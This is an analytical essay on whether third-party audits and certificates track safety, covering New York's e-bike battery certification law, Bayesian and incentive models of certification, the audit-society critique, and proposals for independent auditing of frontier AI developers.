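# Third-party audits and certificates as evidence of safety

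## How certification works and what it would mean for a certificate to track safety

In certification, an outside organisation examines a product, a person or a firm and states publicly that it meets a written set of requirements. The requirements are the standard, the examination is an audit (or, for a manufactured product, usually a laboratory test), and the public statement is the certificate. Credit ratings, vehicle emissions checks and university accreditation all use some version of this arrangement, and researchers and lawmakers have recently tried to extend it to companies that build AI models.

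Someone buying a battery cannot take it apart to learn whether it will catch fire, and most people would not know what to look for. A laboratory can examine it once on behalf of every later buyer. Those buyers then rely on the certificate instead of direct knowledge of the battery, so it matters a good deal how closely the certificate tracks the battery's actual safety.

### From a written standard to a mark on an e-bike

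Fires from lithium-ion batteries, the kind that power electric bicycles, killed 18 people in New York City in 2023. The city made certification compulsory in March of that year. The New York City Council's *To amend the administrative code of the city of New York* (2023), usually known as Local Law 39, prohibits selling, leasing or renting out an e-bike unless an accredited testing laboratory has certified its electrical system to the UL 2849 standard. Batteries sold separately must meet another standard, UL 2271.

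UL Standards & Engagement, a standards organisation, publishes both documents. Whoever writes a standard decides which hazards the tests will cover. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain that if a standard for a coffee pot covers the electrical safety of the cord but omits the heating element, passing the tests is no reason for confidence in the pot.

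Accreditation bodies check and approve the laboratories and other certifiers. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* accepts any laboratory or certifier accredited to one of two international standards, and any laboratory that the federal workplace safety agency recognises. Some commenters wanted only the federally recognised laboratories, but the department kept the wider definition, partly for flexibility. Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with an international standard, and Carnahan and Phelps describe a system of peer assessment in which staff of similar bodies check one another. Since January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), has brought together the international side of this work, but there is still no final authority above the accreditation bodies.

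A maker who wants the mark can go to any approved laboratory and usually pays the bill. New York City's *Accredited Testing Laboratory List* (2025) names eleven, including UL LLC, Intertek and several firms in Shenzhen, but is not exhaustive. The laboratory tests samples against the standard and issues the certificate if they pass. The certificate or the laboratory's name or logo then goes on the bike, the battery or the packaging. Because the laboratory tests only samples, many schemes add surveillance, which means periodic checks, sometimes on units the certifier takes from shops.

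Customers, shopkeepers, city inspectors and perhaps insurers rely on certification but mostly see only the mark, which leaves room for forgery. Reporters for CBS News' *FDNY is trying to curb lithium-ion battery fires* bought two batteries on Amazon that the sellers said had passed the UL test, but UL had certified neither. They also found a label printer on Alibaba offering to make UL stickers, and the fire department told them about a fake sticker on a charger in a home where a fire had killed someone.

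A product can have a genuine certificate and still pose a hazard that the standard doesn't address. In November 2025, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2025) told owners of certain Rad Power Bikes batteries to stop using them immediately, after 31 reports of fire. Rad Power Bikes answered that the batteries met both UL standards, that independent laboratories had retested them during the investigation and confirmed this, and that the incident rate was "a fraction of one percent". The CPSC thought the danger was greatest when water and debris had reached the battery or its wiring. The company said that only significant water exposure, which its manuals warned against, posed a hazard.

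It isn't clear whether the company or the regulator is right. Without a comparable rate for uncertified batteries, we can't conclude from thirty-one fires that certification failed to reduce the risk. But by the company's account, the regulator disputed whether a battery that passed was safe to keep in the house, not the test results.

### Who does the checking

The vocabulary for examiners comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary that two international standards organisations maintain. In a first-party check, the product is examined by its provider, or by an outside consultant working on the provider's behalf and under its control. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, as when a delivery company tests bikes before buying a fleet. ISO/IEC also counts regulators as second parties, reasoning that they represent users. A third party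 is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

The glossary defines independence narrowly, as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. It treats impartiality, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as a separate idea. A laboratory that depends on fees from e-bike makers can therefore count as a third party while having a financial reason to please them.

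Third-party checks cost more than self-declaration and are not always worth it. Carnahan and Phelps note that a supplier's own declaration is generally enough when a faulty product would have minor consequences, or when penalties and recalls can deal with it afterwards.

### Certificates about processes and certificates about outcomes

UL 2849 applies to a product, but many of the most common certificates apply to how an organisation runs itself. ISO 9001, for example, is a standard for quality management. A certified firm has procedures for working out what customers need, monitoring its output, handling complaints and correcting errors. An e-bike factory could hold this certificate even if no laboratory had tested its batteries.

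ISO writes the ISO 9001 standard and the rules for certifiers but does not certify anyone. The IAF was the international association of accreditation bodies. Their joint statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, acknowledges that the requirements concern the management system and that the certificate does not imply a superior product. *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, a similar statement on food safety management, cautions that certified firms may still have to recall products. Both statements nonetheless say that a certified firm should be able to deliver conforming goods, or safe food, consistently, which is a claim about results that can be checked.

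An outcome certificate would attest to results, such as few injuries at a plant or few fires per thousand batteries. Outcomes are often too rare to certify, even though they are what people care about. Take a plant with 50 workers, each with an independent 2% chance of injury in a year. It has about a 36% chance of an injury-free year, while a plant twice as dangerous has about a 13% chance. A clean year is therefore some evidence of safety, but a fair number of dangerous plants would have one by luck. For disasters that strike once in several decades, a clean record is very weak evidence. Auditors look at processes partly because they can observe them on the day of the visit, but this requires the extra assumption that the process produces the outcome.

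A laboratory test is somewhere in between because it measures how a real battery behaves, but under laboratory conditions and before the battery has been through years of rain and potholes.

### How much a certificate should change a belief

A certificate tracks safety to the extent that learning of it should change a reasonable person's estimate of how safe the certified party is. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, works out the minimum condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of safety it reads:

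P(safe | certified) = P(certified | safe) × P(safe) / P(certified)

The left side is the reader's estimate after seeing the certificate, and P(safe) is the estimate before. The estimate rises only if P(certified | safe) is larger than P(certified). Since P(certified) is an average of the rates for safe and unsafe firms, the condition reduces to

P(certified | safe) > P(certified | unsafe)

For a certificate to track safety, safe firms must get it more often than unsafe ones. Almost any honest examination would meet this condition, so the interesting question is how much more often.

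Suppose 10% of firms in an industry are unsafe, and all of them apply. A strict auditor fails 80% of the unsafe firms and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. A lenient auditor fails 10% of the unsafe firms and none of the safe ones. For 1,000 firms the results are:

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe firms certified (of 100) | 20 | 90 |
| Safe firms certified (of 900) | 810 | 900 |
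| Unsafe share of certified firms | 20 / 830 = 2.4% | 90 / 990 = 9.1% |
| Unsafe share of refused firms | 80 / 170 = 47% | 10 / 10 = 100% |

Before seeing any certificate, a reader would put the chance that a given firm is unsafe at 10%. A certificate from the strict auditor lowers this to 2.4%, while one from the lenient auditor lowers it only to 9.1%. The lenient auditor could still truthfully advertise that it never fails a safe firm. But someone relying on a certificate needs to know the number of false passes, which are certificates issued to unsafe firms, and these can't be seen until something goes wrong.

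The auditor's strictness also hurt the 90 safe firms it turned away. The number of wrongful refusals we should accept to avoid one false pass depends on how much harm a false pass could do. That number is presumably large for a dam and smaller for a website.

The quality of the applicants matters as much as the quality of the auditor. Suppose firms learn that the certificate attracts customers, and more firms with something to hide apply, so that 40% of applicants are unsafe. The strict auditor still catches four out of five of them, but 12.9% of the firms it certifies are now unsafe, compared with 10% of the industry as a whole. Someone who knew nothing else about the firms would do better to choose one without the certificate.

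### Selection and treatment

Something like this may have happened with TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites and recorded which ones sent junk mail or installed spyware. Across more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, did appear to be a positive, though limited, sign of trustworthiness.

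The comparison has weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. SiteAdvisor also did not test whether sites followed TRUSTe's rules, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply with them. Some of the bad sites were therefore certified more because of what the standard left out, as with the coffee pot, than because the auditor made errors. The difference would not have mattered to a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

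TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. This could be true without contradicting Edelman's figures, because the two claims concern different effects. Edelman described a selection effect, in which certified parties differ because better or, in this case, worse ones seek certification, while TRUSTe claimed a treatment effect, in which they differ because getting certified changed them. If many dubious sites applied and certification made each one slightly less dubious, the seal would still have been a bad sign.

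A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms combines the effect of certification with any differences in safety that already existed. Suppose certified factories have two injuries a year per hundred workers and uncertified factories have four. The audits may have halved the certified factories' rate from four, or those factories may always have had a rate of two and applied because the audit is easy for a well-run factory. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to estimate what the certified factories' injury rate would have been without certification. One way is to compare their injury records from before certification with the records of similar factories that never applied. A better way is to use a lottery to decide which factories are audited.

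A certificate can help a buyer choose between two suppliers even if it only identifies those that were already safer, but a city government that wants fewer fires needs certification to change what people make, sell or do.

Comparing the same place before and after a rule has a related difficulty, since the rule may not be the only cause of a change. Deaths from battery fires in New York fell from 18 in 2023 to six in 2024 and one in 2025, according to *FDNY reports NYC's first Li-ion battery fire death of 2026* (Mixson, 2026). UL Standards & Engagement, which has an obvious interest as publisher of the standards, linked the decline to Local Law 39 in *Deaths From E-Bike Fires Declining in New York City* (2024). Peteley reported that the fire department credited safety messaging, inspections, outreach and a $1 million advertising campaign.

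The count of fires makes the law's contribution even harder to see. By July 2026 the city had recorded 235 battery fires, up from 138 at the same point in 2025. Nearly all of the increase was outdoors, where fires rose from 48 to 137, while other fires rose from 90 to 98. In 2024 a fire chief told CBS News that the total was about the same as the year before but that fewer fires were in buildings. He took this as a sign that people were keeping the devices outside. Deaths fell even though fires did not, which looks more like the result of a change in where people store and charge batteries than a change in the batteries. Certification may have helped too, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much.

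### Three views, and where they part

People who study certification disagree about what to expect from it. Some think certificates give buyers information they could not get otherwise, and that the prospect of an audit pushes firms to fix problems. Others are more sceptical and think audits tend to turn into rituals in which the firm produces documents, the auditor checks them, and daily work goes on as before. A third group thinks there is no general answer, because an auditor's accuracy depends largely on its incentives.

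The last view differs most from the others on payment. Edelman (2006) pointed out that certifiers earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant. A defender of certification can reply that a certifier with a worthless mark will eventually lose its customers. Edelman doubts this happens quickly, since users who learn slowly may keep trusting a seal because good sites carried it first. Someone who holds the ritual view would expect changing who pays the auditor to make little difference, because even a perfectly honest auditor can spend the whole audit reading procedures.

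The views also imply different accident rates for certified firms. If certificates convey information and improve safety, certified firms should have fewer accidents, and some of the difference should remain after adjusting for selection. If certificates are rituals, little of it should remain. If whether certificates work depends on incentives, the difference should be large under some payment arrangements and absent under others.

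A test that separates safe batteries from unsafe ones may do so less well once manufacturers learn to design for it. The certificate's value as evidence of safety then depends on whether the cheapest way to pass the test is to make a safer battery.

Finally, an auditor can only judge what it can see. TRUSTe had a small staff and relied on user complaints and on what sites certified about themselves. Auditors of AI companies face the same problem, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims.

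## The case that independent certification informs buyers and improves practice

People who defend certification often start from what happens to a market when buyers can't judge what they are buying. Akerlof (1970) worked this out for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. The owner of a car knows from driving it whether it is any good. The buyer knows only what the average car on the market is like, and offers a price to match. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average quality of the cars still for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

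In Akerlof's worked example, the market disappears. In dollar terms, his cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than $1,000. These are worth $500 on average to their owners, and so $750 to a buyer. If the price drops to $750, the average car on offer is worth about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys, even though the cars are worth more to buyers than to their owners.

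The same reasoning applies to safety. A battery maker who pays for better cells can't charge more for them if customers can't see the difference. Akerlof points out that the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, by raising average quality, rather than to the seller who paid for it.

Real markets are rarely this bad, and Akerlof listed several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. The first two probably work less well for safety than for most kinds of quality. Firms protect their brands because disappointed customers stop buying, but someone can use a dangerous battery for years without noticing anything wrong. If the battery then causes a fire, a guarantee is worth only what the firm can pay. An examiner who inspects the product beforehand avoids both problems, if people can trust the examiner. In Akerlof's example, a school's talented pupils lose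 out too if employers can't rely on its grades.

### When a certificate separates safe firms from unsafe ones

Unsafe firms also want the certificate, so it informs buyers best when those firms would lose money by applying. Suppose the certificate is worth 100 to any firm that holds it, and the audit costs 20 whether or not the firm passes. Meeting the standard costs an unsafe firm 120 but a safe firm only 30, because the safe firm already does most of what the standard requires. Firms that meet the standard always pass.

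The safe firm gains 100 − 20 − 30 = 50, so it joins. An unsafe firm that did the work would lose 40. It could also skip the work and hope that the auditor misses the problems. If its chance of a false pass is q, its expected gain is

100q − 20

which is positive only if q is above 20%. The strict auditor in the earlier example, who certified 20 of 100 unsafe firms, is exactly at this point. With a slightly more careful auditor, unsafe firms would not bother to apply. The certificate would then identify safe firms perfectly, although the audit itself would still miss almost a fifth of any unsafe firms that turned up. An audit can therefore make plenty of mistakes and still be useful, as long as it makes few enough to put off the wrong applicants.

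So far the certificate has informed buyers without making anyone much safer, because the unsafe firm does not apply for one or change its practices. The certificate has to be worth more to change that firm's behaviour, perhaps because a large customer insists on it. The table gives each firm's expected gain when the certificate is worth 100 and 200.

| | Worth 100 | Worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm meets the standard | 50 | 150 |
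| Unsafe firm meets the standard | −40 | 60 |
| Unsafe firm skips the work, 10% chance of a false pass | −10 | 0 |
| Unsafe firm skips the work, 30% chance of a false pass | 10 | 40 |

At a value of 200, the unsafe firm does best by meeting the standard, as long as its chance of a false pass is below 40%. Buyers can no longer use the certificate to tell which firms were originally safe, but this hardly matters if the standard covers the right hazards, because the unsafe firm has fixed its problems. Above 40%, the firm does better by applying without meeting the standard, and the higher value makes this more profitable.

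The example generously assumes that the certificate's value stays fixed. If unsafe firms were certified and buyers noticed, the certificate would lose value, and if its value fell below 50, the safe firm would stop seeking certification too. Akerlof's problem would then have moved from the market for products to the market for certificates.

### A shared reputation

A certificate's value also depends on who else holds it. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash describe voluntary environmental standards as clubs. Firms join mainly by doing things the law doesn't require, and in return they share a good reputation that non-members can't use. One member's benefit from that reputation doesn't reduce the benefit to others.

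Each member would still prefer to have the reputation without doing the work. A club therefore needs a way to catch members who shirk, such as outside audits, and a way to punish them, such as expulsion. It also has to decide how strict its standard should be. A lax standard attracts more members because it is easier to meet, but membership then gives outsiders little information and earns a weaker reputation.

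Firms in the same industry share a reputation. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the 2008 Chinese milk scandal and observe that such failures spread distrust across companies and that this distrust can last for years. A careful dairy can't do much about this alone. Joining a club whose members are audited lets it stand apart from careless competitors, but also ties its reputation to other members' conduct. It therefore has a reason to want them audited strictly, though it is less clear whether it wants the same for itself.

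### How Underwriters Laboratories came to test products

Advocates of AI auditing often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the testing organisation behind the UL mark. It began with fire insurers, who had to pay for the fires caused by electric lighting, then a new technology. In 1893 William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago to inspect the electrical installations at the World's Fair for them. The following year he opened a small laboratory there, with insurers' backing, to test electrical materials. Manufacturers later paid for tests themselves.

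Insurers solved part of the problem Akerlof describes. They couldn't judge each lamp or wire in every building they covered, but they had enough money at stake to pay someone who could. They were also unusual customers, because a false pass would cost them money.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that companies will pay for certification if people avoid products that lack it. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage adds that the people who built the electrical safety industry weren't "doomers" about electricity, but wanted to help manufacturers make safe products. The laboratory's long survival is good evidence that its mark was worth paying for. It is weaker evidence that the mark reduced fires, because wiring, building codes and appliances all changed over the same period.

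### Regulatory markets for AI

AI developers know much more about their models than customers, insurers or governments do. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve them. To do so, they could write rules, monitor data from the vehicles and impose fines. Each company would have to have a regulator, but could choose which one and switch.

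This gives private regulators more power than most certifiers have. Clark and Hadfield wanted it partly to attract money and talent. Much of the expertise on how AI systems go wrong is within the companies that build them, and the prospect of paying customers might persuade some engineers to leave and start firms that check models. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on leniency, because a regulator that failed the government's tests could lose its licence.

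*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023; longer version published in a law journal in 2026) focuses more on who decides what counts as safe. Letting engineers write the standards for riverboat boilers did little harm because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what makes a hiring algorithm fair. Hadfield and Clark object that ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, has each business set both its own objectives and the technical details. They want governments, which answer to voters, to set the objectives.

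The proposal looks strongest where governments can measure the outcome, as they can with road accidents. Hadfield and Clark also apply it to the risk that someone uses an AI model to make biological weapons, where we hope there will be no incidents to count. Here a group of experts would license companies that try to break models' safeguards, after judging whether the companies' methods warrant "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable. The experts would in effect be judging a process, much as accreditation bodies do, which seems a weaker check on leniency than an accident rate.

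Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that two or three AI companies may be too few to support a competitive market of regulators, and that a regulator might help its clients cheat to keep their business. They acknowledge, too, that the model cannot supply the political will to regulate. *Both eyes open*, a formal analysis of these markets from 2023, assumes a government powerful enough to make AI companies use a regulator, and leaves open whether new start-ups or existing institutions would do the regulating.

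### Independent verification organisations

Fathom, a US nonprofit, promotes a related scheme. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that a state or federal government set safety goals and authorise independent verification organisations (IVOs) to develop technical criteria and certify companies that meet them. Companies could choose whether to take part, and those that did would receive a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. Legal protection makes the certificate more valuable, which increases the reward both for meeting the standard and for getting certified without meeting it.

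By mid-2026 Fathom no longer wanted the whole scheme to be voluntary. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that participation should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, as with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI systems, and voluntary for more ordinary harms to people and property. This seems right given the arithmetic above. Even a voluntary certificate that works well may leave out the most dangerous firms, and for some risks one such firm could cause a catastrophe.

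Fathom also wants verifiers to test the models with their own tools, instead of confirming that a company did what it said it would. It compares this to crash-testing a car. A verifier that only checked paperwork might pass a company with excellent documents and a dangerous model. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most current proposals, including a pilot that Connecticut has enacted, developers would choose and pay their verifiers.

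### Why publication may not be enough

In theory, AI companies could solve the lemons problem simply by publishing their safety results, but only if readers could check them. The safest company would publish first, the next safest would follow so that nobody mistook it for something worse, and eventually readers would take silence as a bad sign.

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders often can't check whether the most capable AI systems are safe. Some of the details are trade secrets, and others, such as how a model might help someone build a weapon, could be dangerous to reveal. A company may also use a model internally without releasing it, which leaves outsiders nothing to test. Companies rarely publish enough detail to show how they ran their tests or whether they withheld or softened bad results. An auditor with access to confidential material could check these things and publish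 a conclusion, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

Without independent audits, Brundage and colleagues expect adverse selection among developers. A careful company spends more on safety, while a careless one can spend less and make much the same claims. Audits would let the careful company prove the difference to customers and insurers. The benefits depend on wide participation, however. If only responsible companies pay for audits, they bear a cost that their competitors avoid.

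Supporters of audits also expect them to improve practice directly. A company racing to release a model may press its own safety team to narrow the scope of its work or approve the release too early. An outside auditor should find it easier to resist that pressure, and one who works with several companies can pass on what the best of them do. Some evidence supports this already. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But the developers had volunteered for the tests, and we don't know how many of the problems they would have found themselves.

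Several of the people making this case could gain from it. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, as the paper came out. His co-authors include employees of UL Solutions, a testing company, and of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models. Brundage lists Fathom among AVERI's funders, so the two campaigns are not fully independent of each other. The arguments may still be sound, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, particularly since Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist.

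### What would count for and against this view

If certification informs buyers and improves practice, certified firms should have a lower accident rate than similar uncertified firms. Part of that gap should appear when a firm starts preparing for its first audit, because that is when it changes its practices, and the improvement should last between audits. Stricter auditors should produce larger gaps. Buyers should also learn to prefer certificates from stricter auditors, since otherwise little would stop lax certifiers from taking their business.

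The clearest evidence against this view would be that certified firms are no safer than others, or are less safe, as Edelman found with TRUSTe's privacy seals. If certified firms are safer but were already safer by the same margin before they applied, only the claim that certification improves practice would fail. Evidence that firms improved on what the auditor measured while injuries, fires or defaults stayed the same would also count against the view.

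The lack of a gap in accident rates between certified and uncertified firms is harder to interpret when every firm has to be certified. In the example with a certificate worth 200, a strict auditor leads every firm to meet the standard, so no uncertified firms remain to compare them with. A researcher would then have to compare accident rates before and after the requirement, or find firms that happened to get auditors of different strictness.

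## The case that audits become ends in themselves

Sceptics doubt the assumption behind the case for certification, that firms prepare for an audit by becoming safer. They think a firm often finds it cheaper to make itself easier to audit. An honest and competent auditor may then approve a firm whose daily work is as dangerous as before.

### Making organisations auditable

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997) is the best-known statement of this view. Power, who teaches accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), wanted to explain why Britain had begun to audit so many things besides company accounts. He traced the growth to political demands for accountability and control. According to LSE's summary of his research, direct government was giving way to supervision through regulators and organisations' own internal controls. A ministry that doesn't manage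 a hospital needs another way to find out how the hospital is doing. Organisations therefore adopted numerical measures so that they could be audited, and Power argued that these measures changed how the organisations worked.

Suppose a chemical plant requires a supervisor to sign a permit before anyone enters a storage tank. An auditor who visits for three days can't watch most of the entries, so she asks to see the permits. The plant's managers learn to keep the permits complete, and may appoint someone to chase missing signatures. The auditor can confirm that the permits are in order, but she doesn't know whether the supervisor tested the air in the tank before signing.

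Power used the term "systems audit" for an audit that inspects "the auditee's own system for self-monitoring" rather than the work as it happens. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a hostile commentary on a chapter Power wrote in 1994, quotes this description. Power also thought that an organisation gains legitimacy by submitting to an audit, almost regardless of what the auditor does. The public tends to expect auditors to catch fraud or an approaching collapse, while auditors promise much less. In his view, this gap suits both auditors, who can charge fees that match the high expectations, and regulators, who appear to have matters under control.

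He did not want to abolish audits. In The Independent in 1994, he wrote that without strict external oversight there were strong tendencies towards fraud and waste. But he complained that Britain had relied too heavily on a narrow kind of audit and had let it displace more local, face-to-face forms of accountability.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Even if audits establish little, organisations may keep paying for them because having them reassures outsiders. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many of their departments, job titles and written procedures because the people they depend on see these as signs of a properly run organisation. A plant with a safety department may find it easier to get contracts and insurance, whether or not the department prevents any accidents.

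The formal structure can interfere with the work, however, and outsiders may make incompatible demands. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations cope by decoupling, or keeping the structure in place while staff carry on much as before. They also expected such organisations to avoid close inspection, which would reveal that the work doesn't match the structure, and to rely on everyone's good faith instead.

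In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rule, but the rule does little to achieve its goal. The chemical plant has policy–practice decoupling if a supervisor signs a week's permits on Friday afternoon without having visited the tank. It has means–ends decoupling if he completes every item on the checklist before signing, but the checklist omits the gas most likely to kill someone.

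A better auditor could catch the Friday signatures, perhaps by arriving unannounced or comparing the permits with the gate records, but would still have to pass the plant with the bad checklist, because it meets the standard. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common, partly because closer monitoring makes it harder to ignore a rule outright. If they are right, making auditors more independent will solve less of the problem than reformers hope, and more will depend on what the standard requires.

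### Three claims about measures and targets

Sceptics often support their case with a law about measurement that they attribute more or less interchangeably to Campbell, Goodhart or Strathern, although the three made different claims.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wrote in the 1970s about how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers made the figure misleading by leaving complaints unrecorded unless they had solved them. They also damaged the justice system itself by helping burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessions to other unsolved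 burglaries, some of which the burglars had probably not committed.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. The pressure he described also varies with how much people stand to gain or lose. He noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, although voting had far more safeguards. He thought they were right, because for a long time hardly anyone had gained from corrupting the census.

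The economist Charles Goodhart, discussing British monetary policy, said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something (quoted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*). This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose factories with weekly safety meetings have half as many injuries as others, mainly because careful managers tend to hold meetings. If a standard then makes the meetings compulsory, careless managers will hold them too. The meetings will no longer predict injuries, even if every factory reports both honestly.

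The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on audit in British universities, that a measure stops being a good one once people adopt it as their target. Her claim is the most sweeping of the three because she neither qualifies it with "tends to" nor mentions how strong the pressure is. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

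A measure can lose its power to distinguish for a good reason, though. In the earlier example of a certificate worth 200, buyers could no longer tell which firms had originally been safe only because the unsafe ones had fixed their problems. Of the three sentences, only Campbell's implies that the thing measured gets worse. Elsewhere in her paper, however, Strathern writes that audit "jeopardizes the life it audits". In *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000), she writes that audits appear to test academics' performance, while "everyone knows" they test how amenable academics are to being audited.

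### How effort moves to what the auditor can see

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why measuring one thing can damage another. In their model, an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays for results on the measured tasks, the employee works harder at those, partly by taking time from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out. Where tasks compete for the same time and attention, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, argues that research assessment may similarly push academics towards journal rankings and away from riskier questions.

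A small example shows how this could work for safety. Suppose a plant has 10 units of effort to divide between two kinds of work. One is visible to the auditor, such as writing procedures and keeping training records. The other is not, such as listening to an operator who thinks a valve sounds wrong. Each is of little use without the other, so let

safety = √(audited effort × unaudited effort)

If a plant splits 10 units of effort equally between work the auditor measures and work the auditor doesn't, and safety is the square root of the product of the two, then safety is √(5 × 5) = 5. If the plant moves to 9 units of measured work and 1 of unmeasured work, the auditor's indicator rises from 5 to 9, while safety falls to √(9 × 1) = 3. Anyone relying on the audit would think the plant had improved a great deal.

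How much safety a plant gives up depends on how much the audit matters to it. Suppose its managers also care about safety for its own sake, and treat each extra unit of audited effort as worth *w* points of safety. They choose the split that maximises safety + *w* × audited effort, which gives a safety level of 5/√(1 + *w*²).

| *w* | Audited effort | Unaudited effort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
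| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.33 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The harm done by pressure to pass audits grows from almost none to serious as the pressure increases. Supporters of certification want certificates to be valuable enough that unsafe firms bother to earn them, but making certificates more valuable can also draw effort away from work that no auditor sees.

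ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* describes research by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood on how English hospitals responded to a four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments. Some diverted effort, as in the example, by bringing in extra emergency staff and cancelling scheduled operations elsewhere while performance was being measured. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances until they were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission, or put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. These tricks are closer to Campbell's corruption of the indicator, because they improved the figures without moving effort into care. The essay argues against targets, and its examples show that gaming happened but not how common it was.

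Another target was meant to make it easier to see a family doctor. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* cites a survey in which 30% of patients said their practice would not let them book three or more working days ahead. The article points out that regulation by targets assumes that the measured part can represent the whole and that what the target omits doesn't matter.

### When the argument fails

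The two-effort example assumes that total effort stays at 10, but a plant that wants a certificate might hire someone instead. If it raises audited effort to 9 and keeps unaudited effort at 5, safety rises to √45, or about 6.7. Even if the plant cuts some unaudited work, safety still rises as long as at least 2.8 units of that work remain. Audits therefore reduce safety only if the plant takes a lot of effort from other work, so a sceptic has to show more than that staff spend extra time on paperwork.

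The effect of an audit also depends on where the plant starts. A plant with no written procedures and poor training records might start at 1 and 9, where safety is 3. An audit that moved it to 5 and 5 would raise safety to 5 with no additional effort. If one kind of work could fully replace the other, so that safety was the average of the two, the split would make no difference.

The argument also weakens as the audited measure gets closer to the goal. If the auditor could observe safety itself, a plant that wanted the best score would choose 5 and 5. A laboratory that tries to make a battery overheat comes closer to this than an auditor who reads the battery maker's procedures. The maker could still be tempted to cheat by sending the laboratory specially built samples, but honest efforts to raise the score would mostly make the battery safer.

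### Criticism of Power's thesis

Power's claim went well beyond saying that some audits divert some effort. Maltby objects first that he never defines an audit. Power wrote that how people use the idea of an audit matters more than what audits "really" are, which lets him treat medical, environmental and financial audits as examples of one thing. Maltby replies that some standards do help to separate electrical products that electrocute people from those that don't. Her objection seems fair, because whether a certificate indicates safety may depend on the differences between audits that Power sets aside.

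Maltby also thinks his account explains away all disagreement. In his account, public demand for more audits is a sign of anxiety, a failed audit creates demand for further audits, and anyone who defends auditing looks gullible. Although she doesn't use these words, her complaint amounts to saying that the thesis is hard to falsify.

Maltby's third objection concerns evidence. In 2003 Power wrote that the challenge for researchers was to gather evidence of negative consequences, but setting out to find such evidence is an odd way to test whether audits have them. Maltby cites a 2004 study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, which found no dramatic increase in the role of audit. They suggested that the idea of an audit explosion was "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that its supporters had looked mainly at places where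 auditing had grown.

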